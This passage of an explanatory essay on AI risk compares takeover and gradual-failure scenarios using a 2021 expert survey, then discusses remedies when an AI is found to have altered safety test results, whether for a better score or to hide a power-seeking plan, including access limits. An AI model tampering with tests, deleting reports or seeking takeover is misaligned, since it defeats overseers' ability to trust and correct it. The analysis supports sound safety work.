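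Uuk and colleagues didn't assess passive loss of control, so their findings can't show which of the two failures is more likely.

Expert opinion gives only a dated comparison. In 2021 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability between several kinds of scenario. These were the average answers:

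| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A single superintelligence takes over | 16% |
| Influence-seeking systems take over (Christiano's second part) | 16% |
| AI systems pursue what people can measure (Christiano's first part) | 18% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The two takeover scenarios together received 32 per cent, less than twice as much as the gradual failure. That ratio is much smaller than the DeepMind researcher's 20 to 1, although the questions differed. The survey also can't isolate wrong goals, because a single superintelligence might take over to pursue exactly the goal its developers gave it. The respondents answered before much of the experimental evidence existed.

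### Remedies when the cause is uncertain

A company that finds its AI has altered the results of a safety test may have to respond before it knows whether the AI was trying to get a better score or hide a plan to gain power. More accurate tests help if the AI is pursuing test scores, but an AI that is seeking power may pass those tests too, and the company may then trust it with more responsibility.

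Carlsmith distinguishes shaping what an AI wants from limiting what it can do. He compares this to crime, which societies reduce both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Limits on access help against both a wrong goal and a deliberate takeover. A police AI that can't change the crime database can't delete reports, whether to improve its figures or to hide an attack.

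Critch argues that people should also change the conditions AI systems operate in. In the accidental war story, a more reliable detection system makes a false alarm less likely, while an agreement between the two countries could stop a false alarm from becoming a war. Less competitive pressure on companies would likewise give a system with the wrong goal less time to do damage, and a system planning a takeover fewer opportunities.

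Restricting an AI also makes it less useful. Carlsmith points out that an AI that runs a company has to seek some power, because it has to win customers, raise money and outdo competitors. Its developers have to teach it which kinds of power it may pursue, and they could get that goal wrong too.
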